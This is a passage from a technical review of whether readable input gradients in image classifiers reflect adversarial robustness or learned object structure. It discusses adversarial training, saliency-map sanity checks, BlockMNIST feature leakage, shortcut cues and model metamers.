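This loss comes from *optimal transport*, the problem of pairing the points of two distributions to minimize the total distance between partners. Serrurier and colleagues prove that, for the ideal network, the gradient at an image lies along the line to its partner in the other class. In the earlier example with images $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, the ideal network is $f(x)=x_1$, with gradient $(1,0)$. Subtracting the gradient from $(1,0)$ once gives the boundary point $(0,0)$, and subtracting it again gives the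 other image. The shortest attack is therefore also a step towards a real member of the other class.

The logit-shift argument does not apply with two classes, because adding a function to the single output would change its sign for some images. The gradient therefore describes the decision. Serrurier and colleagues also measured the correlation between the importance that a gradient map assigns to groups of pixels and the fall in the class score when random values replace those pixels. On ImageNet, the correlation for the 1-Lipschitz network was 0.240, which is low but much better than the 0.004 for an ordinary network.

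The maps also matched the image regions people had marked as important more closely than those of over 100 other networks did, including one trained to match them. The 1-Lipschitz ResNet-50 was less accurate on ImageNet, at 67% compared with 75%. Following its gradients also gave less clear results on ImageNet than on faces or clothing, which Serrurier and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of defining a transport plan between every pair of 1,000 classes.

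*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes work on 1-Lipschitz networks, reports that heat maps of important pixels did little to help users understand models in complex cases, though they were good enough to reveal biases in simpler ones. This is a reason for caution about all such maps.

### Readable pictures from networks with little robustness

If strong robustness were necessary for readable gradients, adversarial training with a tiny budget would not produce them. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them with ten steps of PGD:

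| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Attack budget 4/255 | Attack budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The gradients traced the object at every training budget, even the smallest. When Aggarwal and colleagues changed images much further along the gradients, to 32/255, cats turned into dogs and trucks into cars. The network with the smallest budget lost no clean accuracy and was somewhat robust. It classified a third of images correctly under attacks four times as large as its training budget, though stronger attacks would probably lower that fraction.

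Small adversarial budgets also gave more useful maps. Aggarwal and colleagues used networks trained only on bird species labels to draw boxes around the birds in photographs. The share of correctly placed boxes rose from 60.37% with ordinary training to 77.93% with the smallest budget, then fell to 69.93% with the largest. This resembles the rise and fall across the three regimes of robustness.

*SmoothGrad* makes a gradient look cleaner without changing the network at all. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, computes the gradient for each copy and averages the results:

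$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla f_y(x+u_i)$$

SmoothGrad averages a network's gradients over noisy copies of an input. Noack, Ahern and colleagues, in *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, use 50 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the average of the gradients is also the gradient of the network's average output, so SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a smoothed network. They add that SmoothGrad maps tend to look sharper than a standard network's own gradients.

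The fine ripple described earlier, a sine wave with a frequency of 10,000, shows why averaging helps. Averaging over noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies a wave of frequency $k$ by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$. With $\sigma = 0.001$, the ripple's slopes are multiplied by $e^{-50}$ and practically vanish, while the function's broad slopes remain.

But the network people use still contains the ripple and is as easy to attack as before. SmoothGrad describes a different function, which may be a poor classifier if the network never trained on noisy images. In Serrurier and colleagues' correlation tests on standard networks, SmoothGrad scored lower than the plain gradient in five of eight comparisons, higher in two and the same in one, so the tests don't show that its cleaner maps are more faithful.

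A standard network can also produce recognisable pictures if the search changes coarse and fine detail separately. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) write the change to an image as a sum of changes at several resolutions. This turned ordinary classifiers, and the CLIP models that match images with text, into image generators. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) likewise produces pictures in many subjects and styles from models built to recognise images.

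The resolution of a search affects which part of the gradient it follows. Suppose the gradient in a block of 16 by 16 pixels consists of a shared value of 0.1 plus an independent random value of about 1 at each pixel. At any single pixel, the random part is about ten times as large as the shared part. A search that moves the whole block together follows the sum over all 256 pixels. In that sum, the shared parts add up to 25.6 and the random parts mostly cancel, leaving about 16, so the coarse search follows the shared pattern.

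Engstrom and colleagues' objection to earlier picture-making methods applies here, because the smoothness comes from an assumption built into the search. But the assumption is the same for every class, so the differences between pictures of different classes must come from the network. Standard networks evidently contain recognisable information about classes, even though their plain gradients look like noise. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that adversarial training mostly cleans up features that are already there.

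### A defence with readable perturbations

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also used several resolutions to build a defence. Their classifier receives a stack of blurred, noisy and slightly shifted copies of each image and combines predictions from several of its layers, using a rule that limits the influence of any single layer. They were guided by what they call the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. Attacks on their classifier looked meaningful, and optimising an image towards a class produced a recognisable picture of that class.

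Without adversarial training, they reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-100 accuracy was about five percentage points higher than that of the best specialised method at the time.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the classifier with the published code and tested it again at the same budget:

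| Evaluation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, AutoAttack | about 72% | about 48% |
| Zhang and colleagues, AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, attacks adapted to the defence | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The first row includes larger models and longer training than the public code provides. The last two rows come from 100 test images per dataset, with an uncertainty of one to three percentage points. Fort found a bug in an earlier version of the re-evaluation that allowed perturbations up to ten times too large. The table gives the corrected figures.

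Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to *gradient masking*, in which the gradient near an image does not lead an attack to the nearest adversarial example. The classifier's randomness and its rule for combining layers made the loss surface extremely spiky, so standard attacks failed even though adversarial examples existed nearby.

A gradient can be readable without leading to nearby adversarial examples, because readability and robustness depend on the loss over different distances. The recognisable pictures came from long searches that started from a blank image and followed the broad slope of the loss, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst point within a very small distance of a photograph. The classifier's design probably also made the gradients look more readable, since any gradient that passes back through the blurred copies comes out smooth.

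Zhang and colleagues conclude that arguments based on human vision or interpretability can help build intuition for a defence but are not trustworthy evidence that it is robust. They point to ME-Net, an earlier defence that also had readable perturbations and turned out to be only modestly robust. Even their own successful attacks sometimes produced readable perturbations, including one that changed a cat into a dog, though others had no obvious meaning.

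### Training the gradients themselves

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the usual experiment. They trained classifiers to have readable gradients, without showing them any attacked images, and then measured their robustness. Their objective adds a second term to the usual classification loss:

$$L_{\text{CE}}(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla f_c(x),\,g(x,c)\big)\Big]$$

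For each of the $C$ classes, the new term compares the direction of the class output's gradient with a target $g(x,c)$. It does not penalize the gradient's size.

Nobody knows the correct readable gradient for an image, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitute targets. The simpler targets point from the image $x$ towards a representative $r_c$ of class $c$, so $g(x,c)=r_c-x$. The representative was an arbitrary training image from the class, the average of the class's images, or the one nearest to $x$. For the more principled target, they subtracted a diffusion model's score for all images from its score for images of class $c$. By Bayes' rule, the difference is the gradient of $\log p(c\mid x)$, the decision part of the logit gradient.

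The trained classifiers did have gradients that changed images into recognisable members of other classes. Ganz and colleagues tested them with AutoAttack. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | L2 budget 0.5 | L-infinity budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Target: one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Target: class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
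| Target: nearest image of the class | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Target: diffusion scores | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

The diffusion targets gave nearly as much robustness to L2 attacks as adversarial training, but lowered clean accuracy more. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 labelled training images in ten classes, they did much better than adversarial training, with 65.96% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 compared with about 46%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 29.25%, close to the 30.51% from L2 adversarial training. A larger $\lambda$ made the gradients more readable and the classifiers more robust. But Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that the method brought only small benefits on TinyImageNet, which has more classes.

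The single-image target is the most revealing case. If a network matched it exactly, with $\nabla f_c(x)=r_c-x$ everywhere, its outputs would have to be

$$f_c(x)=-\tfrac12\lVert x-r_c\rVert^2+\text{constant}$$

With equal constants, such a network assigns an image to the class whose representative is nearest in pixel values. Following its smooth gradients leads to a recognisable picture of a cat, but the only information it contains about cats is one photograph. The trained networks do not match the target exactly, because they are also trained to classify well. Still, training with this crude target raised robust accuracy against L2 attacks from zero to 46.63%, so a network does not have to learn much about a class to have readable gradients or this level of robustness.

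Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues went further and used a target with no information about classes. They trained the Swin Transformer so that its gradient for every class pointed in the direction of the photograph's edge map. On ImageNet, the network reached 76.80% accuracy on clean images and 35.02% robust accuracy at 4/255, about 60% of the figure for adversarial training.

A network could satisfy this objective with a logit shift alone, which would not make it more robust. The measurements suggest that a logit shift accounts for part of the change. The correlation with edges was 0.61 for the class gradient but 0.39 for the loss gradient, which a logit shift does not affect. The gain in robust accuracy shows that training also changed the network's decisions.

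Noack and colleagues used an objective that aligns the direction of the correct class's gradient with a target map and also penalises the gradient's size. They ran controls to separate the effects of direction and size. The targets were SmoothGrad maps, mostly from an adversarially trained network. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10 with 40 steps of PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Ganz and colleagues.

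| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity budget 4/255 | L-infinity budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Penalty on gradient size only | 85.41% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Target: robust network's map, pixels shuffled | 85.70% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Target: standard network's map | 84.39% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| Target: robust network's map | 85.69% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
| Adversarial, L2 budget 80/255 | 90.34% | 59.43% | 25.37% |

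At 4/255, training with a shuffled, unreadable target raised robust accuracy by about 28 points, probably because the objective still shrinks the gradient. Putting the pixels back in order added another 17 points. On handwritten digits, Noack and colleagues shuffled increasing shares of the pixels, and robust accuracy fell steadily even though the gradients became smaller. Robust accuracy therefore depends on the content of the target as well as the size of the gradient.

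The successful targets came from a network that was already robust, so they may have helped for some reason other than readability. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) studies input gradients as a way to transfer robustness from one model to another. Noack and colleagues reply that SmoothGrad maps, which look clearer than the robust network's plain gradients, usually worked better as targets. At 8/255, for instance, robust accuracy was 14.25% with SmoothGrad maps and 8.2% with plain gradients. This does not fully answer the objection, because SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and that average may also describe the robust network more reliably. The targets that Ganz and colleagues used avoid the objection because they came from photographs or a diffusion model.

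### Necessity, sufficiency and evidence

The robustness figures below come from different datasets and attacks, so they give only a rough idea of how the methods compare.

| Method | Readable? | Robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | No |
| Adversarial training, usual budgets | Yes | Yes |
| Randomized smoothing | Yes | Yes, with a guaranteed distance |
| Gradient penalty with smooth units | Yes | Yes, 51.6% on ImageNet at 4/255 |
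| 1-Lipschitz network with transport loss | Yes, but less clearly on ImageNet | Yes, with a guaranteed distance |
| Adversarial training, budget 1/255 | Yes | Weakly, 4.5% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
| SmoothGrad on a standard network | Clearer than the plain gradient | No |
| Multi-resolution search on a standard network | Yes | No |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | Yes | Weakly, about 11% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
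| Gradients trained to match diffusion scores | Yes | Partly, 24.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
| Gradients trained to match edges | They follow edges | Partly, 35.0% on ImageNet at 4/255 |
| Gradients trained to match a robust network's maps | Yes, by design | Partly, 14.3% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |

A network can have readable gradients without adversarial training. It can also have them without being strongly robust, as the re-evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere showed. Every method described here that made a network strongly robust also made its gradients readable, so strong robustness may be enough to produce readable gradients, but nobody has proved this for deep networks.

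A weaker connection between readable gradients and robustness does hold in these experiments. Every network whose plain gradient is readable, without averaging or a special search, resists attacks somewhat better than a standard network. This need not be true in general, because a logit shift could make a standard network's logit gradients readable and leave its robust accuracy at zero.

The value of readable gradients as evidence depends on how often they would appear in a network that had not learned the structure of objects. Let $S$ mean that a network has learned this structure, and $R$ that its gradients are readable. Bayes' rule gives

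$$\frac{P(S\mid R)}{P(\text{not }S\mid R)}=\frac{P(R\mid S)}{P(R\mid\text{not }S)}\times\frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not }S)}$$

Suppose 90% of networks that have learned the structure have readable gradients, and 30% of networks that haven't learned it do too. Seeing readable gradients then triples the odds that a network has learned the structure. If the training objective directly rewards readable gradients, nearly all networks will have them whether or not they have learned the structure, so seeing them hardly changes the odds.

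Adversarial training does not specify how gradients should look, so readable gradients are better evidence of what a network has learned when they come from adversarial training than when the network was trained to produce them. But the gradient penalty, which only limits the size of gradients, produced very similar edge-following ones, so even in an adversarially trained network, readable gradients may reveal little about what it has learned about objects. Effects that the training objective did not target are more informative. For example, Ganz and colleagues set targets only at the training images, yet the gradients remained meaningful well away from them.

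## Tests on data whose relevant features are known

Photographs come with no record of which pixels a network should use, so researchers cannot check a gradient against a correct answer. Some have therefore made images in which they know which parts contain information about the label. Others have deliberately damaged a network to see whether its explanations change.

### Randomising the network

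A *saliency map* scores each pixel by its importance to a network's output. The simplest example is the plain input gradient. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a network trained on ImageNet and randomized its weights block by block, from the output layer down to the input. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change as they randomize the weights.

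The plain gradient did change, but Guided Backpropagation, a method that discards negative values while computing the gradient, produced almost the same picture with trained and with random weights. Some other methods multiply the gradient by the image, and their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the weights in several blocks had been randomized. The signs of the pixels' importance no longer matched those in the original map, but a viewer looking only at the outline would have missed this.

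Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training images and did no better than chance on new ones, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as important.

Several of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. This can happen even in a one-layer network that slides a 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. Pixels in an even region all have the same pattern of active units, so they have the same gradient, but the pattern changes at an edge. The edges therefore show up even if the filter's weights are random.

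Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the gradients of robust models follow the edges in a photograph. This is a reason for caution in interpreting them, since a gradient that outlines a dog may look that way partly because of the image and the architecture.

Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence too, because it shows only that a map depends on the weights. A perfect map with its pixel ranking reversed would pass just as easily. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new type of classifier and takes the large change in its maps to suggest that they highlight what the model really sees. The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on them.

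### Keeping the top-ranked or bottom-ranked pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more for the prediction. Their measure, DiffROAR, extends ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the kind of test that Kim and colleagues had applied to gradients. They trained a network and ranked the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. They then made two altered copies of the dataset, one keeping only the top $k$% of pixels in each image and the other only the bottom $k$%, with all other pixels set to zero. Finally, they trained a new network of the same architecture on each copy and compared the accuracies on test images altered in the same way:

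$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}(\text{top }k\%)-\text{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k\%)$$

If the new networks reach 70% accuracy with the top pixels and 55% with the bottom ones, the score is 15 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to the new networks than those with the largest.

| Dataset | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
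|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | Fully connected | Positive | Positive and considerably higher |
| Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) | Fully connected | Mostly no better than a random ranking | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | Negative when keeping under 40% of pixels | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes) | ResNet18 | Negative when keeping under 40% of pixels | Positive |

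On SVHN, with 10% of the pixels kept, the robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the standard network. Training with a larger perturbation budget raised the scores on all four datasets.

Not every standard network scores negative. When Shah and colleagues kept 20% of the pixels, standard versions of three other convolutional networks scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, compared with roughly 15 for adversarially trained versions. The evidence that robust networks do better is therefore more consistent than the evidence that standard gradients are worse than random.

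Shah and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 with loss gradients. The standard networks again scored below zero when less than about 30% of the pixels were kept, and the robust networks scored above zero. A logit shift could in principle account for the earlier scores, but it does not affect loss gradients.

A score may fall below zero because a standard network's gradient can be largest in flat regions of an image, as in Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' ImageNet network. If the same is true of these ResNets, the top-ranked pixels come mostly from patches of sky or wall, and a new network can learn little from them, even though the first network may be very sensitive to small changes in those patches.

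### Information in the pixels and use by the network

Like Kim and colleagues' test, DiffROAR measures how informative the chosen pixels are, not whether the original network used them. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and each determines the label, but the original network gives one a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. Its gradient, $(1,0)$, correctly identifies the pixel it uses. But a new network does equally well with either pixel, so DiffROAR is zero, the same as for a random ranking.

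Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes the new networks learn the same features as the original. Some evidence suggests that networks with the same architecture learn similar features from the same data, but the new networks are trained on images with most of their pixels blacked out. The blacked-out pixels create strong contrasts throughout the image, which may hide the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues say standard networks use. If so, the measure would underrate the gradients of any network that relies on such patterns.

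The mask's shape may also affect the results. If a robust gradient traces a dog, the mask keeps a dog-shaped set of pixels, and the new network may recognise that shape regardless of the pixel values. The holes in the other copy of the dataset have the same outline, so it's unclear which of the two accuracies would increase more.

Testing the original network on the altered images would avoid the assumption about what new networks learn, but the network may fail only because it wasn't trained on such images. Shah and colleagues tried this version and consider it unreliable, especially when few pixels remain. The ResNets showed the same contrast between standard and robust training, but the fully connected networks had positive scores with both kinds of training.

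### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST to remove the doubt about which pixels matter. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the *null block*, holds the same pattern for both classes, a square crossed by lines. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or the bottom block.

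Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Blanking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions, so the digit alone must determine the answer. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted almost only the digit. The same difference appeared in a fully connected network and a ResNet18, with other pairs of digits, and with all ten digits as classes.

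Shah and colleagues suspected that standard networks' gradients were highlighting places where the digit appears in other images, which they call *feature leakage*. To test this, they built BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the top block. Standard networks trained on these images had gradients that highlighted the digit and suppressed the null block, as the robust networks' gradients had on the original dataset.

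The control is convincing because it changes only the position of the digit. It also shows that in some tasks a standard network's gradient is neither noisy nor misleading. But in most photographs the object could have appeared elsewhere in the image, so leakage is probably common.

SmoothGrad makes the map cleaner, but it still highlighted the null block in standard networks. Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and measures how the output changes, did too. Neither method showed this leakage in robust networks.

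On four image datasets, Shah and colleagues found that standard gradients were at least ten times larger after training than before, and uncorrelated with their earlier values. The noise in these networks' gradients therefore seems to come mostly from training itself, rather than from weights left over from random initialisation, as in the earlier two-pixel example.

### A theorem and a ten-coordinate example

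Shah and colleagues proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of BlockMNIST. Each input has $d$ blocks, all with a little noise. One of the first $d/2$ blocks, chosen at random, also holds the signal, which is a fixed pattern multiplied by the label $y=\pm1$. The theorem applies to a network that has one extremely wide hidden layer and is a *max-margin classifier*. Among networks whose weights have the same total size, a max-margin classifier has the highest possible score for the correct class on the training example where that score is lowest. An earlier result shows that if training converges, it produces such a classifier.

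If the noise is weak enough, there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient has the same nonzero length on each of the first $d/2$ blocks and is zero on the rest. The gradient excludes blocks that never contain the signal, but it does not show which block contains the signal in a given image. The theorem proves that such a classifier exists, not that every max-margin classifier behaves this way.

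The smallest useful case has ten coordinates and no noise. One of the first five coordinates is $+1$ or $-1$, which is also the label, and the other nine are zero. For inputs close to the data, the classifier in the theorem computes, up to a constant factor,

$$f_{\text{standard}}(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$$

Shah and colleagues could not work out the corresponding classifier for adversarial training, but they conjectured that it is proportional to

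$$f_{\text{robust}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\Big[\max(0,\,3x_i-1)-\max(0,\,-3x_i-1)\Big]$$

This function ignores any coordinate between $-1/3$ and $1/3$. Suppose the second coordinate is 1 and an attacker can change every coordinate by up to 0.35:

| Quantity | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the attack | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient on the first five coordinates | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 3, 0, 0, 0) |
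| Gradient on the last five coordinates | All zero | All zero |
| Score after the worst attack | −0.75 | 0.75 |

The attacker lowers all five coordinates by 0.35. In the standard network, this lowers the score by 1.75, from 1 to −0.75, and reverses the answer. In the robust network, the signal coordinate still contributes 0.95, and the other four subtract only 0.05 each because most of each change falls in the range where the function is flat. The threshold that protects the network also removes the empty positions from the network's gradient.

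When Shah and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on these data, the gradients matched this pattern. The gradients of standard networks weighted all five possible positions equally, while those of networks trained against changes of 0.35 highlighted only the position with the signal.

The conjecture can't be correct exactly as stated. They propose it for attack budgets close to 0.5, but with five possible positions, an attack larger than 0.4 defeats the function above. Raising the function's threshold from 1/3 to 1/2 lets it withstand any attack smaller than 0.5. The explanation of the gradient still holds, because any threshold between zero and one removes the empty positions.

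### What each gradient leaves out

Shah and colleagues conclude that the standard networks' gradients badly violate the assumption that larger gradients mark more relevant pixels. They are right if the question is which part of this image led to the answer, since a user who saw the null block highlighted would wrongly conclude that it did.

But the gradient correctly describes how the output would respond to a change. Raising any of the first five coordinates does raise the standard network's score. On BlockMNIST, the network has to respond to a digit in either block, so its output can change if strokes of a digit begin to appear in the null block. On BlockMNIST-Top, the gradient does not highlight the bottom block, which is consistent with the networks' accuracy falling to about 55%, close to chance, when the digit moves there. In both datasets, the standard gradient marks where the network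 responds to digits.

The robust gradient is a better answer to the question about this particular image, but it can miss positions the network uses. If we set the fourth coordinate in the example above to $-1$, the robust network's score falls from 2 to 0, so the network uses that position even though its gradient there was zero. A blank region in a robust model's gradient therefore means that small changes in the region have little effect, not that the network would ignore a new object there.

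Both gradients are faithful in the narrow sense that each shows how its own network responds to small changes in the input. Adversarial training produces a network whose response happens to match what people usually want a saliency map to show.

### The letter "A" as a distractor

Srinivas and colleagues used a similar dataset to measure a network's behaviour without ranking pixels or training a new network. They placed a handwritten digit above or below the letter "A", which was the same in every image and carried no information about the digit. They added random noise to the digit alone or the letter alone and compared how much the noise in each case changed the output of a ResNet18.

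The standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit. The adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter, relative to the digit, and its gradients were readable. Srinivas and colleagues say this supports their hypothesis that readable gradients lie on the signal manifold, as the gradients of an ideal classifier do.

The experiment confirms that the robust network responds less to the irrelevant part of the image. It also suggests that a standard network can treat the two parts differently despite leakage. Random noise changes the image only slightly along the few directions to which a standard network is most sensitive, so a gradient can be large in a region where noise has little effect.

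The distractors in this dataset and BlockMNIST, a letter or a square that never changes, are easier to ignore than the varied background of a photograph.

### Backgrounds as shortcut cues

In these artificial datasets, only the digit gives information about the label. Photographs also contain *shortcut cues*, features that predict the label in the training data but are not part of what the label means. If cows usually stand on grass, a network can use the grass to recognise cows, and a faithful gradient would then highlight the grass.

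Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, asked whether adversarial training makes networks rely more on such cues. They began with a linear model that predicts a number $y$ from an input $x$ with weights $\theta$. Under attacks of size $\varepsilon$, the largest possible squared error on one example is

$$\big(|y-\theta\cdot x|+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_*\big)^2$$

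where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the same dual norm as in the gradient penalty. The model can reduce the last term by spreading its weight over more features, including shortcut cues.

For example, let the label be $+1$ or $-1$, and suppose that one feature describes the object and always equals the label, while another describes the background and nearly always does. All the weights below give the correct score whenever the background matches the object:

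| Use of the background | Weights (object, background) | Largest change, L2 attack | Largest change, L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | (1, 0) | ε | ε |
| Used | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.71ε | ε |
| Used, with values of ±3 | (1/2, 1/6) | 0.53ε | 0.67ε |

An attacker with an L2 budget has to divide it between the two features, so using the background makes the model more robust. An L-infinity attacker can change both features by the full amount, so the background helps only if its values are larger than the object's. The full analysis by Moayeri and colleagues, with two object features and three cues, gives the same pattern. But the models that used the cues made larger errors when the background no longer matched the object.

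Tests of the prediction on photographs compared standard ResNets with 20 adversarially trained ones, half trained against L2 attacks and half against L-infinity attacks. One test used ImageNet-9, in which researchers had cut out objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The background gap is the fall in accuracy when the new background comes from a random class instead of the object's own class. Nine of the ten L2 networks and five of the ten L-infinity networks had a larger gap than the standard networks. For a ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 5, swapping the background removed 18.9% of the accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

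Waterbirds, a set of images of land and water birds pasted onto land and water scenes, gave similar results. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear in front of a matching scene. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's representation fixed and trained only a new output layer. For all ten L2 networks and six of the ten L-infinity networks, mismatched scenes lowered accuracy more than they did for the standard network of the same size. Because only the output layer was trained on Waterbirds, this test shows which information the representation makes easy to use, not what adversarial training on Waterbirds would do.

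They also used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in people's homes, often in unusual positions. Robust networks lost more accuracy on it than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. These networks did not lose more than predicted on photographs damaged by blur or noise, where objects still appear against their usual backgrounds. This fits the explanation, but ObjectNet also varies the viewing angle, which changes how the objects themselves look.

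The evidence that adversarial training makes networks rely more on the background is good for L2 training and mixed for L-infinity training. Some wide ResNets trained against L-infinity attacks relied less on the background than standard ones, and Moayeri and colleagues say that their theory does not explain this. Robust networks are also less accurate. The ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 5 classifies 56.13% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 75.80% for the standard one. A network that has lost fine detail about the object may depend more on the background because it has less other information to use.

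These findings fit Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a robustly useful feature. An attacker who can make only small changes can't turn a meadow into a lake, so the background survives an attack better than the fine texture of fur or feathers. Adversarial training selects features by how hard they are to change, and many of the hard-to-change ones are not part of the object.

A robust model's gradient can therefore be readable and faithful without being semantic. Moayeri and colleagues measured accuracy and sensitivity to noise, not gradients, so their results do not show whether a person would notice a model's reliance on background from its gradient alone.

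### A planted colour cue

Moayeri and colleagues also added a shortcut cue to CIFAR-10. They raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, making most images from five classes redder and most from the other five greener. In the strongest version, the colour matched the class group in 95% of images. They then trained ordinary ResNet18s and attacked them on test images that kept the cue.

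The networks were more accurate under attack when the cue was stronger. The accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest cues was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. This contradicts the simple claim that shortcut cues cause adversarial vulnerability. A shift of 0.25 across the 1,024 pixels of one channel has an L2 norm of about 8, which is 16 times the common L2 budget of 0.5, so an ordinary attack can't remove it.

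This experiment used networks with standard training, so it shows only that a visible shortcut can help against attacks, not that adversarial training makes a network prefer one. To test whether readable gradients expose a shortcut, a researcher could train a robust network on such images, then remove the colour to confirm that the network relies on it. People who did not know about the colour cue could then look for it in the gradients.

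A gradient map that shows only the size of the gradient at each pixel does not outline a uniform tint, so viewers might overlook a model's reliance on the tint even if the map were perfectly faithful. People notice edges and object parts more easily, so judging a model by its readable features may make shortcuts that have a shape easier to detect than those that don't.

### Misleading feature visualisations

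A *feature visualisation* is an image optimised to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Engstrom and colleagues used such images to label units in robust networks as detectors of stripes or red limbs. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) warns that feature visualisations are unreliable and can be made to mislead.

A readable image can strongly activate a unit without showing what the unit does in normal use. For example, a unit that detects whiskers could have a second branch that doesn't respond to any photograph but responds very strongly to one artificial picture of a wheel. Optimising an image for the strongest response will produce the wheel if the search finds that branch. On photographs, the unit still detects whiskers and the network's accuracy is unchanged.

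Adversarial training doesn't rule this out, because the optimisation can move an image far outside the training budget, where a hidden branch could respond without affecting robust accuracy. A partial safeguard is to look at the test photographs that activate the unit most, as Engstrom and colleagues did. In the example, those photographs would show whiskers, revealing that the wheel is misleading.

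## Whether people and brains respond to what robust models respond to

An image that strongly activates a model may look meaningful without showing how the model treats ordinary photographs. Researchers can learn more from a transfer experiment, in which they optimise an image on a model, show it to a person or an animal, and measure whether the response matches the model's. Some experiments test which changes to an image the model ignores, and others test which changes it is sensitive to.

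### How to make a model metamer

In colour vision, metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same. A *model metamer* is a synthetic input that produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural input. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made metamers from many networks and asked people what each one showed, in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). If a network ignores only differences that don't matter to people, people should recognise its metamer of a dog as a dog.

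To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded the activations $A$ that a photograph produces in one layer. They then started from random noise and changed its pixels over 24,000 steps of gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed, to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert A-A'\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

where $A'$ are the activations of the synthetic image. Engstrom and colleagues had run a very similar search on the second-to-last layer of robust networks and judged the results by eye. Feather and colleagues repeated it at several depths in each network and measured how well people recognised the results.

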